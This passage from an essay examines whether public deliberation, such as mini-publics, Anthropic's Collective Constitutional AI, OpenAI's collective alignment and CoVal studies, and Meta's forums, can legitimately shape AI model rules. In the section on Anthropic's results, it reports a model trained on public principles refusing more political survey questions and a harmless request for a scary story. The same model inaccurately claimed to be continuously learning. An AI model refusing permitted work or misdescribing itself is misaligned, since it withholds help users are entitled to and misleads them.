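where each *p* is the share of people choosing that response. If the choices split evenly, two people match a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. If 75 per cent choose one response and the rest divide evenly, they match about 59 per cent of the time. A sentence with 95 per cent support and a match rate of 40 per cent has settled very little. The cases need to come from people on opposing sides, because an organiser who picks only easy ones can make almost any principle look clear.

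The organiser can also force a trade-off. Most people will say that a model should be accurate and respectful, because they don't have to give anything up by saying so. It is harder to say which should give way when a grieving user asks the model to confirm something false. In the Finnish survey, 58 per cent agreed that Swedish speakers should be able to get services in their own language, while 53 per cent thought that the state and municipalities spent too much on such services. At least 11 per cent must have agreed with both. To learn what those people wanted, a researcher would have to ask which services they would cut.

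Finally, each side can restate the other's view. Participants who want the chatbot to decline would write the best case for a frank answer, and those who want a frank answer would judge whether it represents their view. The judges should also see statements from their own side for comparison, without knowing which side wrote each one. This can expose agreement that rests on a misunderstanding, for instance if people accepted "balance" because they wrongly thought the other side meant the same thing by it. The exercise tests understanding rather than agreement, since someone can describe a view accurately and still reject it. It also favours people who write well, so a moderator may need to help others word their statements.

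Both the first and last questionnaires should include the concrete cases and the trade-offs, so that the organiser can see whether the discussion resolved any of the conflict.

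## Does a small group's view count for people who were not in the room?

Even if a mini-public on chatbots passed every one of these tests, it would include a few hundred people at most. Almost none of the people who ask the chatbot about abortion will have been there to hear the experts and meet people on the other side. A developer that adopts the group's rule needs a reason why it should also count for people who weren't.

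### What the public would think

Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont’s Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, argues that a good mini-public shows "what the people would think about an issue under good conditions". If a random sample starts out with the same opinions as the population and changes its mind after deliberating, the population would presumably have done the same if it had deliberated too. The claim is counterfactual because it concerns opinions that most people do not hold.

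Fishkin's example is Japan, where the government was considering in 2011 whether to replace its pay-as-you-go pensions with individual investment accounts. In a Deliberative Poll, support for the accounts fell from 69 to 29 per cent once participants had thought about carrying the investment risk themselves. An ordinary poll would have suggested that the public wanted the accounts. According to Fishkin, the government eventually followed the logic of the deliberated opinion.

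Inferring what the public would think from what a small group concluded requires a sample that resembles the population even in ways nobody has measured. It also requires that deliberation under "good conditions" produce roughly the same result each time. If two balanced briefings with different framings would produce different majorities, it is hard to say which one the public would have joined.

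### Why Lafont thinks outsiders have no reason to defer

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) argues that mini-publics appeal to people because they seem to be both a mirror of the public and a filter that improves its raw opinions. But even if the sample is perfect, she argues, the more deliberation improves the participants' opinions, the less those opinions match the public's. The Japanese participants resembled their country when they arrived, and by the end most of them disagreed with it. She thinks it would be usurpation to present their final view as the voice of the people.

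An outsider also cannot assume that she would have joined the majority, because the participants in the minority heard the same evidence, talked for just as long and reached the opposite conclusion. Lafont does not object to following a group that shares one's values, as someone might follow Oxfam on poverty. But a random sample contains every set of values in the country, and nobody knows in advance which will prevail.

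Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls deference politically blind when you have no reason to expect the decision to match the one you would have made yourself with the relevant information. This is different from not knowing the subject, because you can sensibly follow someone on a technical question you don't understand if you have reason to think they want what you want.

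Lafont would still hold mini-publics, but to provoke public debate instead of settling it. When deliberators disagree with most of the public, a minority that already shared their view can challenge everyone else to examine the deliberators' reasons. On her account, an AI developer should publish the panel's arguments and let other people contest them before treating the panel's rule as the public's own.

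### What her critics reply

Fishkin says that following a mini-public need not be blind, because a well-run one produces identifiable reasons for its change of mind. He adds that a government has to decide something, and can listen to people before or after they have thought about the issue. He compares this to a jury that votes both before and after the trial, where nobody would base a conviction on the first vote. The comparison works well for information but less well for values, because a jury mostly decides what happened, while the abortion default also depends on how much people care about frankness or influence.

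He accepts that a mini-public is second best. He would prefer Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay everyone to deliberate in local groups. This would answer Lafont's objection because almost nobody would be left out, but no country has tried it.

An outsider may also be able to learn more from the Japanese figures than Lafont allows. If support for the accounts fell from 69 to 29 per cent, at least 40 of every 69 initial supporters, or 58 per cent, stopped supporting them. An outsider who liked the accounts therefore had some reason to think she would have changed her mind if she had taken part. Because a Deliberative Poll records individual answers, its organisers could also report what happened to people who began with her opinions and values. That would improve her guess, but it wouldn't give her the justification that Lafont believes a democracy owes to people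 who live under its rules.

Bächtiger and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, propose a middle position called semi-blind deference. In their view, how far someone should rely on a mini-public depends on the type of issue, how firm her own opinion is, whether the recommendation agrees with it, and how large the majority was. If she leans one way and 70 per cent of the mini-public agree with her, she can reasonably accept the recommendation without looking further. If the majority disagrees with her, she should look at its arguments and at other sources.

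This seems about right for a low-salience question, such as how easily users can override a chatbot's tone. But a user who already thinks that refusing to discuss abortion is cowardly would also have to read the panel's reasons, and most users will never know that there was a panel.

### When everyone else got a vote

A few governments have put an assembly's proposal to a referendum, which shows whether people outside the assembly accept it. British Columbia is the clearest case because the proposal reached the ballot unchanged. In 2004, an assembly of 160 residents finished months of study, public hearings and deliberation on the province's electoral system. More than 90 per cent of them backed the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates for several seats at once. The ballot question in May 2005 said that the assembly had made the recommendation.

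Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) reports 57.69 per cent in favour, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. The reform failed because the law required 60 per cent.

Most voters knew little about the proposed system, so many seem to have judged it by who was proposing it. Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, cite survey evidence that people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. But people who already wanted reform may also have followed the assembly more closely. About three-fifths of voters mainly wanted to know whether its members were people like them. Warren and Gastil see this as sensible trust, like the trust people place in a doctor whose work they can't check.

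When the province voted on the same system again in 2009, support fell to 39.1 per cent. Warren and Gastil attribute this to the public having forgotten the assembly, but other changes over those four years could also explain it. If they are right, trust in an assembly lasts only as long as people remember it. In a third vote, in 2018, 61.3 per cent chose to keep the existing system, but that ballot offered different alternatives, so the result does not show how voters judged the assembly.

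Oregon has tested a smaller version, in which 24 voters spend five days on a ballot measure and write a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet. In 2010, one panel voted 21–3 against a popular measure on mandatory minimum sentences, but the measure still passed. In an online experiment, about two-thirds of people who saw no information or only the official explanation supported the measure, compared with 40 per cent of those who read the panel's page. The page contained arguments as well as the panel's vote, so the experiment can't show whether readers were deferring or persuaded. Readers also became more likely to think they needed more information, which Lafont would presumably welcome.

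Enthusiasts usually cite Ireland. Its voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015, with 62 per cent in favour, after a constitutional convention had considered it. In *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland*, Glennon (2024) notes a striking match on abortion between the 64 per cent of assembly members who favoured access without restriction and the 66 per cent of voters who later approved the constitutional change.

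The match is less informative than it looks because the two groups were answering somewhat different questions, and Glennon thinks there was already a public consensus for liberalising the law. The assembly added a detailed framework, which a parliamentary committee broadly endorsed. The government promised to legislate along those lines if the referendum passed, so voters could see what a yes vote would mean in practice.

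### What changed before the votes of March 2024

On 8 March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that had also begun in a citizens' assembly. Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* reports that 67.7 per cent voted against a wider definition of the family and 73.9 per cent against a new article on care, on a turnout of 44.4 per cent.

The assembly wanted to replace a passage about women's "duties in the home" with a duty on the state to support care. The wording changed before it reached the ballot, according to Glennon and The Irish Times' *Leo Varadkar unsure Citizens’ Assembly wording on carers stronger than proposed amendment* (2024).

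| Stage | What the state would have to do | Which care |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | "take reasonable measures to support" it | In the home and the wider community |
| Parliamentary committee | "take reasonable measures to support" it | Inside and outside the home and family |
| Ballot | "strive to support" it | By family members for one another |

The government therefore narrowed the care that the article covered and, in Glennon's view, weakened the duty. Leo Varadkar, then prime minister, said he was unsure that the assembly's wording was stronger. The *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024), by Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, says that "strive" carried some force, but notes that the constitution already used the word in an article that courts cannot enforce.

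The family amendment would have protected families founded on "other durable relationships". The government did not legally define the phrase or explain in detail what would change in tax, inheritance or immigration. Among those who voted no, 38 per cent gave the poor definition of "durable relationships" as their main reason, and 32 per cent said the wording was confusing or unclear. On the care amendment, 24 per cent of no voters said the wording was unclear. People also had little time to work out what the changes meant. Parliament passed the bills on 24 January, 44 days before the vote, and An Coimisiún Toghcháin now wants at least 60 days between the order that sets a polling date and the vote.

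The assembly's care proposal was never on the ballot, so these results don't show that the public overruled the assembly. Some people may have voted no because they wanted a stronger duty, and others because they wanted no change. An AI company could easily create the same confusion. If a panel recommends that a model "must" summarise both sides and the company's drafters write "should try to", the company can't claim the panel's support for the final text. It should at least publish both versions and explain the change.

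### Does it help to tell people who took part?

In late 2022, 1,308 adults in Ireland read about a fictional decision by parliament on a universal basic income of €200 a week. Parliament always decided against the reader's preference, and in most versions a mini-public had first recommended that decision. When the mini-public closely mirrored the population, readers thought the process was fairer and were more willing to accept the outcome than when parliament had acted alone. Both effects were about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a few sentences of text.

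The gain in perceived fairness fell by about half when people who disagreed with the reader were over-represented on the panel by five percentage points, and by a similar amount when graduates were. It disappeared when people who disagreed were over-represented by 20 points.

This standard is harsh because, in a country split evenly on an issue, a fair lottery for 100 seats will give one side at least 55 of them over a third of the time.

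People may be less sensitive to the composition of real assemblies. During Luxembourg's climate assembly in 2022, researchers gave residents accurate information about who was taking part, and on average this made little difference to whether they would accept the recommendations. But residents who were sceptical of such processes became more accepting when they learned that groups they belonged to had a fair share of the seats.

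In an experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues, decisions seemed more legitimate to participants when the government had consulted a citizens' assembly than when it had consulted nobody, but expert advice and written consultations helped more. Stressing that the assembly was representative or deliberative made no noticeable difference. Polling was the only form of advice that made decisions seem less legitimate.

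In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) found in Ireland that the legitimacy gained from a mini-public can vanish when the authorities don't follow its recommendations. A company that convenes a panel for publicity and then ignores its advice may gain no legitimacy from doing so.

All of these experiments concern governments. People can't vote out an AI company as they can a parliament, so a company's panel might matter more to them, or they might dismiss it as marketing.

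### Who accepts the invitation

Most people invited to take part decline. The acceptance rate was 3 per cent for the G1000, a Belgian mini-public, 7 per cent in British Columbia and 8 per cent for a Dutch forum on electoral reform. Those who accept tend to be better educated, more interested in politics and firmer in their opinions than those who don't. Lisbon's assembly did not balance its membership, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* finds that its participants, like elected politicians, were more likely to have white-collar jobs and more formal education.

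The usual remedy is stratified selection, in which citizens' assemblies hold a second lottery among volunteers to balance the group's makeup. This can correct the share of graduates, but not the differences between non-graduates who volunteer and those who don't.

Suppose half of non-graduates use chatbots, and 4 per cent of these users accept an invitation to discuss AI, compared with 2 per cent of non-users. Two-thirds of the non-graduate volunteers will then be chatbot users. Even if the organisers give non-graduates the right number of seats, chatbot users will probably fill about two-thirds of those seats.

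Organisers could add chatbot use to the characteristics they balance, but they can balance only a few at once. Two sexes, four age groups, three levels of education and five regions make 120 combinations, more than a panel of 100 can fill. Organisers therefore usually match each characteristic separately, and they seldom set targets for political attitudes. For a panel on AI, it would be worth dropping one of the usual targets to balance trust in AI companies, since people who distrust these companies have an obvious reason to decline an invitation from one. Company surveys that rely on volunteers have the same problem.

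### What a weekend leaves out

Even a perfectly balanced panel does only part of what democratic publics do. Some political scientists criticize AI companies for treating random selection and deliberation as the whole of democracy. People mostly form their political views in unions, churches, parties and campaigns, and they go into politics to win something. Because these groups last, their members learn to bargain, and they accept losing today because they may win next time. A mini-public disbands when its meetings end, and its members have no standing to object if the developer later changes the rule.

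Two American cases show that long-lasting groups can reach a compromise or work together without one. When the United States revised the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys, doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first but later had to include patients and donor families. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. In Minnesota, the ISAIAH coalition includes churches, Islamic centres, child-care providers and others. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members and some of its other groups supported the ruling. They never settled the question, but years of regular meetings had given them reasons to stay together, and the next year they helped pass one of the most generous packages of social legislation in the country.

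Neither case involved a random sample, which would have struggled to achieve the same result. A randomly chosen panel can recommend how a chatbot should discuss abortion, but it can't promise that churches or abortion-rights campaigners will accept the answer.

Organised groups have the opposite weakness, because they speak for people who join groups, and many of a chatbot's users belong to none with a position on how it should behave. They are also slow, and a decade is a very long time for a behaviour specification. A developer could reasonably use a mini-public to hear from people whom no organisation represents, and give organised groups a continuing right to challenge what the developer does with the result. Their challenges would carry more weight if the developer did not also control the forum, which is one argument for an assembly independent of the AI labs.

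## What did AI companies find when they asked the public how models should behave?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how an AI model should behave, and both reported broad agreement. The participants voted on statements, ranked answers or rated criteria on their own. Unlike participants in Meta's forums, they never discussed the questions with one another. Their answers are therefore closer to those people give in a Deliberative Poll before deliberating than to those they give afterward.

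### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Claude's constitution was a list of 58 short principles that Anthropic had drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered an alternative list from the public and trained a model on it. Huang and colleagues believe this was the first language model trained on principles from the public.

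A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added this screen because pilots without it attracted a lot of spam. They thought it would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But the screen required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the participants were a sample of Americans who were already following AI.

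They used a version of Polis that required 30 votes before anyone could add a statement. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers turned into a constitution in four steps:

1. **Moderation.** They removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible statements, and reworded some others. This left 275.
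2. **Scoring.** Polis found two opinion groups. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other.
3. **Selection.** The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The cut-off fell at 0.723, a score that a statement reaches if about 85 per cent of each group agrees with it.
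4. **Merging.** They combined similar statements and reworded the results as instructions for choosing between two responses, which gave 75 principles.

The median score was 0.70, so at least half of the 275 statements fell short of the cutoff. Some failed because the groups disagreed, including one that would have had the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another that would have had it put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers had written both of these themselves because they wanted to include some controversial ideas. Their starting statements about marginalised communities, free speech and support for democracy also have no clear counterpart in the final list.

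The public constitution has no principle for choosing between liberty and the common good when they conflict, though a model still has to respond in such cases. The researchers settled on 95 ideas to keep the two constitutions comparable, and did not claim that agreement ran out after that number.

Filtering does not explain all of the agreement. Huang and colleagues also measured how evenly people split on each of the 275 statements, from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. The median was 0.25, which means 87.5 per cent of people took the same side if nobody passed. They suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides", but they did not break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so they have no evidence of how partisans voted. People also readily agree on statements such as "AI should be respectful".

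Merging participants' statements removed some of their detail. In one statement, a participant asked the AI not to "inject its opinion" and to stick with facts, which answers the abortion question fairly directly. The researchers combined this with a request for proven facts into a principle that the AI should prefer facts over opinion. A model could follow that principle by giving mostly facts and then a short opinion.

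### What the votes did to the model

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare pairs of responses against a constitution's principles and then trains the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard one, keeping everything else the same.

The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. This fits the public constitution, which has a principle about people with disabilities.

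On questions from political opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model refused to answer more often, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. If they are right, people who voted for impartiality got a model that refused more often, although nobody had asked them whether that was what they meant. Under the constitution, the model should also give information that reflects all sides, which could just as well mean summarizing those sides as refusing to answer.

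Some of the individual replies show how far a popular sentence can travel from what its supporters probably had in mind:

- The public constitution favours the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model apologised and refused. The standard model wrote one.
- Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was continuously learning and improving. The standard model answered, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training.
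- Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model said it had no view. Here the public's emphasis on facts seems to have worked as intended.

The reply about learning also shows two principles in conflict, because the same constitution requires responses to be as truthful as possible. Huang and colleagues selected each principle separately and left the model to balance them.

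Some of the agreement in this project was substantive. Large majorities in both groups wanted an AI to identify itself as one and to ask for clarification when a question is unclear. Those instructions are specific enough to train a model on and to check. But the list also includes instructions to choose the response that is "most acceptable" or has "the most good qualities", which are almost purely surface consensus. The finished text contains no political conflict mostly because of filtering.

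Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour, asking them to judge particular cases, and letting them deliberate.

### What OpenAI's 80 per cent means

OpenAI took up the idea of using particular cases. It had already run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, these early results influenced some of OpenAI's edits, though the company did not think they reflected broad opinion. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

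Participants judged sample responses instead of reading the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, and rated some criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions about how to reply. For the abortion question, a participant might have compared the full text of a refusal, a summary and a frank opinion.

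To compare these rankings with its own rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

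The 80 per cent figure measures how often people agreed with a model's reading of the Spec, not how often they agreed with each other. If it counts pairs of responses, random guessing would score 50 per cent. Two participants who each matched the model on 80 per cent of the same pairs might match each other on only 60 per cent, because they could disagree with the model on different pairs.

An average can also hide low agreement on the hard cases. If people matched the ranker 93 per cent of the time on 70 per cent of the comparisons and only half the time on the rest, the overall figure would still be 80 per cent. The low scores on politics and sex suggest a similar split, though probably a smaller one.

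The agreement may also depend on which model did the ranking. OpenAI notes that the Spec leaves a lot open and that another model might apply it differently. The ranker had also already been trained on human preference data, so it may have matched participants partly because it had learned what people like. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would test this. If it still agreed with participants 80 per cent of the time, the figure would be very weak evidence that the public supports OpenAI's rules.

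Even so, this is better evidence of substantive agreement than the votes on Anthropic's principles, because participants judged actual answers. A participant who favoured "objectivity" in the abstract had to show which answer she thought was objective. The study does not test for meta-agreement, because nobody asked participants what they thought the disagreements were about.

### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

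OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into amendments. In one, a reasoning model looked for places where participants and the ranker disagreed, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and a reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But no researcher could read every answer with many more participants.

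OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the data could not show. OpenAI was less willing to change rules that rank high in the Spec's order of authority. The study concentrated on preferences that participants shared.

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the study by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign. The new wording appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version).

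This was a clarification, because the old text already permitted such content. Participants had less success where they disagreed with OpenAI. According to OwnYourAI, many favoured more tailored political content, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI postponed this, saying it fitted its existing intentions but needed more research and product work.

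The October 2025 version kept both restrictions. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters who is interested in AI policy says he is thinking of voting for a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring them to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

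That reason is a good one, but participants had little opportunity to consider it. They judged one conversation at a time, and this father may want a tailored answer. They were not judging whether a company should make personal political persuasion available to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI acknowledges that participants did not weigh trade-offs between principles, and that they considered erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on the model.

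If OpenAI did not follow the public on tailored persuasion because people had not thought enough about the consequences, their agreement with other parts of the Spec may be just as unconsidered. A Deliberative Poll could have briefed people on both the father's request and the risk of mass manipulation before asking them again.

OpenAI also did not ask participants whether its final proposals reflected what they meant. A researcher or a model had inferred these general rules from the participants' rankings of particular answers. Anthropic's project had the opposite problem, since people voted for general rules without seeing the answers those rules would produce.

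### CoVal and the reasons behind the rankings

In January 2026, OpenAI published the criteria that participants in the same study had rated and written. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which values shaped people's preferences. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each participant rated six suggested criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this). Participants could also add their own criteria, which only they rated.

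The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as a request to be neutral and also take one side. That left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, which they released in two forms. The full set keeps all the usable criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including those that conflict with one another. The core set keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

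The three examples below show what happens to a disagreement on the way from the full set to the core.

| What the user asks | Criteria that pull apart in the full set | What the core says |
|---|---|---|
| Would a universal basic income help the US economy? | Let the user reach a conclusion, or give both sides and then reach one | Let the user reach a conclusion |
| What are the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal? | Avoid moral or religious commentary, or include Islamic context and point out patriarchal power | Stay neutral in tone and mention gender equality, with nothing about religion |
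| How can a manager legally avoid hiring women? | State a clear moral objection, or keep a non-judgmental tone | Warn about the law and challenge the stereotype, with nothing about moral objection or tone |

On hiring, both conflicting criteria had positive average ratings. A developer that saw only the core would not know that participants had asked whether the model should condemn the manager's request. The model will still have to take some tone with him, so whoever trains it will have to choose that tone.

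Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants, and that any single score builds in a particular compromise when preferences are split. The agreement in the core is therefore a result of deliberate filtering, and readers can consult the full set to see what was removed.

Whether criteria are compatible is also partly a matter of opinion. One user asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core for this prompt requires the model to stay neutral and avoid personal opinions, and also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would see no conflict between these criteria, but a religious parent with traditional views probably would. One of OpenAI's models received credit for the affirmation even though its reply mostly left blanks for the parent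 to fill in with the family's beliefs.

The full set also needs care, because the published examples show only whether each criterion's average rating was positive or negative. An average of 2 could mean that everyone mildly approved, or that half the raters gave the criterion 10 and the other half gave it −6. The formula for scoring a response against the full set also gives one enthusiastic rater a lot of influence. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated at an average of 5.

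### Do the criteria predict what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether people liked the responses that scored well on the criteria. They recruited 982 people for a second study, 685 from the first study and 297 new. For 140 of the prompts, they took the response that the original participants had ranked highest and had a language model rewrite it in two ways, once to follow some of the criteria and once only to make it more helpful and clear. People then ranked all three versions.

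| Comparison | Responses | Full set | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual choices, second study | Three versions of the crowd's favourite | Just over 60% | Just over 60% |
| With the crowd's average ranking, second study | Three versions of the crowd's favourite | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| With the crowd's average ranking, first study | Four responses simulating different views | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Each figure is the share of pairs that the score ordered correctly, so guessing would get about half. The results were similar for new and returning participants, which suggests that the criteria reflect more than the tastes of the people who wrote them.

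The difference between 60 per cent and 0.75 comes from averaging. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer response A to response B. A score that favours A matches the group's overall preference but is wrong for 40 of them. The 0.75 figure is useful for predicting what a group will prefer on average, while the 60 per cent figure gives a better idea of how many individuals would be happy with the result.

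The first study's figures are surprisingly low, given that participants had written the criteria after seeing the responses being scored. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies, because the responses differed and those in the first study covered a wider range of scores. But they found that their scores predict preferences better when the gap between two responses is large, so the wider range should have raised the first study's figures.

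A likely reason is that the second test was also easier because all three responses came from the same favourite and so probably took much the same position on the contested issue. The original four represented different views about how to answer. The criteria may work well for distinguishing a thorough summary from a sketchy one, but less well for determining whether people want a summary or a frank opinion. A developer facing the abortion question needs to know which of those people want.

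This would also explain why leaving out the conflicts made so little difference. In the second study, the full set of criteria and the core ranked about 90 per cent of the pairs the same way. If the responses did not differ on the contested points, criteria about those points could hardly affect the ranking.

Hitzig and colleagues also scored five of OpenAI's models and concluded that the models largely matched the crowd's preferences, because every score was well above 50 per cent. They interpret such scores as meeting about two of the four core criteria, a modest standard for a match. They also warn that a higher score is not always better, since some of the crowd's criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

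CoVal doesn't show meta-agreement, but researchers could use its data to look for it. Participants both ranked responses and rated shared criteria, so a researcher could test whether people who agree on the criteria also agree on the responses, much as the Deliberative Reason Index does. With about 17 people per prompt, the result for any one prompt would be noisy, but researchers could combine results across the 986 prompts.

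### What role public input plays now

In March 2026, OpenAI listed public feedback as one of several things that lead it to revise the Model Spec, along with problems staff find in testing, changes to safety policy, and new products. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes since 2024, but the company is not obliged to follow it.

Judging from its published descriptions, OpenAI does not consult the public on every revision of the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified the rules on relationships with teenagers and on questions with false premises, but they do not mention a survey. The October revision came with an open invitation to disagree. This may bring in useful criticism, but it mostly reaches people who already care about the Spec, and it can't show how much of the public agrees with it. CoVal appears to be the latest consultation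 with published data, and its criteria date from the 2025 study.

Claude's current constitution shows no visible sign of public voting and is a very different kind of document from the 75 principles that Americans chose in the earlier project. Its guidance favoring balance on political subjects resembles the public's emphasis on objectivity, but Anthropic's staff could easily have written it without a vote.

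To show that the public had influenced the text, Anthropic would have to publish which passages it changed in response to what participants said. The 2024 project came close to doing this. Huang and colleagues released the votes, printed both constitutions, and listed the statements they had merged, so outsiders can trace a participant's statement to the final principle and see what was lost.

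## What changes when people deliberate about AI before answering?

Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects answered on their own. Since 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run Deliberative Polls in which people discussed AI with one another before answering. Meta, which owns Facebook, organised three of the four polls described below with the lab and calls them Community Forums.

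| Forum | Subject | Countries | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2023 | Chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| Meta, October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 1,033 |
| Six companies, November 2025 | AI agents | India, US | 503 | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Meta, November 2025 | AI glasses | India, US | 550 | Yes, size not stated |

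AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as making a payment.

According to Meta, the participants met online in groups of 8 to 10, and software moderated the discussions. People exchanged reasons, but the software limited each turn to 45 seconds.

### The 2023 forum on chatbots

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people, of whom 9.4 per cent took part. The control group came from people who had also expressed interest, which makes it a better comparison than the one in Dallas. But only 39 per cent of those invited to deliberate did so, while 74 per cent of the control group finished the second survey, so the participants may still have been keener than the control group.

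The table shows how much further the participants' average rating moved than the control group's, on a scale from 0 to 10. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |
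| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.70* | −0.30 |
| Use the user's emotional cues if the user knows | −0.01 | 0.62* | 0.61* | 0.15 |
| Draw on international perspectives even if they conflict with local ones | −0.55* | −0.09 | 0.49* | −0.25 |
| Give answers that some may find offensive if the user knows | −0.65* | −0.15 | −0.23 | 0.33 |
| Help with a relationship without the other person knowing | −0.73* | 0.45* | 0.27 | −0.27 |

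Across all 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. Deliberation changed some opinions, but most ended up roughly where they would have been without it.

The clearest change was on privacy. Before deliberating, 44 per cent of American participants favoured letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user, and 36 per cent were against. Afterwards, 34 per cent were in favour and 52 per cent against. Spanish participants also went from leaning in favour to leaning against. Support for using past conversations reached at least 78 per cent in every country if users knew about it and could delete their history.

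Some large changes also occurred in part in the control group. Among Americans who deliberated, support for keeping an entertaining chatbot to its intended role rose from 43 to 58 per cent. But the average rating rose about half as much among people who had not deliberated, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

Opinion sometimes moved in opposite directions in different countries. Brazilians became less willing to have chatbots draw on international perspectives, while Spaniards became more willing. The opposite results for Brazil and Germany on relationships are less convincing, because the German participants' rating barely changed while the German control group's fell by more than half a point. The two German groups had also differed significantly on 13 proposals before the event.

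### Did people come to agree?

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement in the 2023 forum by the variance of people's ratings. Disagreement among participants fell on 40 of the 44 questions, with a median fall of 9.3 per cent, but it also fell by 5.8 per cent in the control group. Much of the apparent convergence therefore came from asking people the same questions twice. In an earlier Meta forum on bullying in virtual reality, disagreement rose on 28 of 71 questions among participants, but on only two in the control group.

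Goyal and colleagues also examined whether people's positions relative to one another changed, for example whether someone who began more sceptical than another participant ended up less sceptical. Their figures imply that about 34 per cent of pairs switched order among the 2023 participants, compared with 31 per cent in the control group, so deliberation reshuffled opinions only slightly more than answering twice did.

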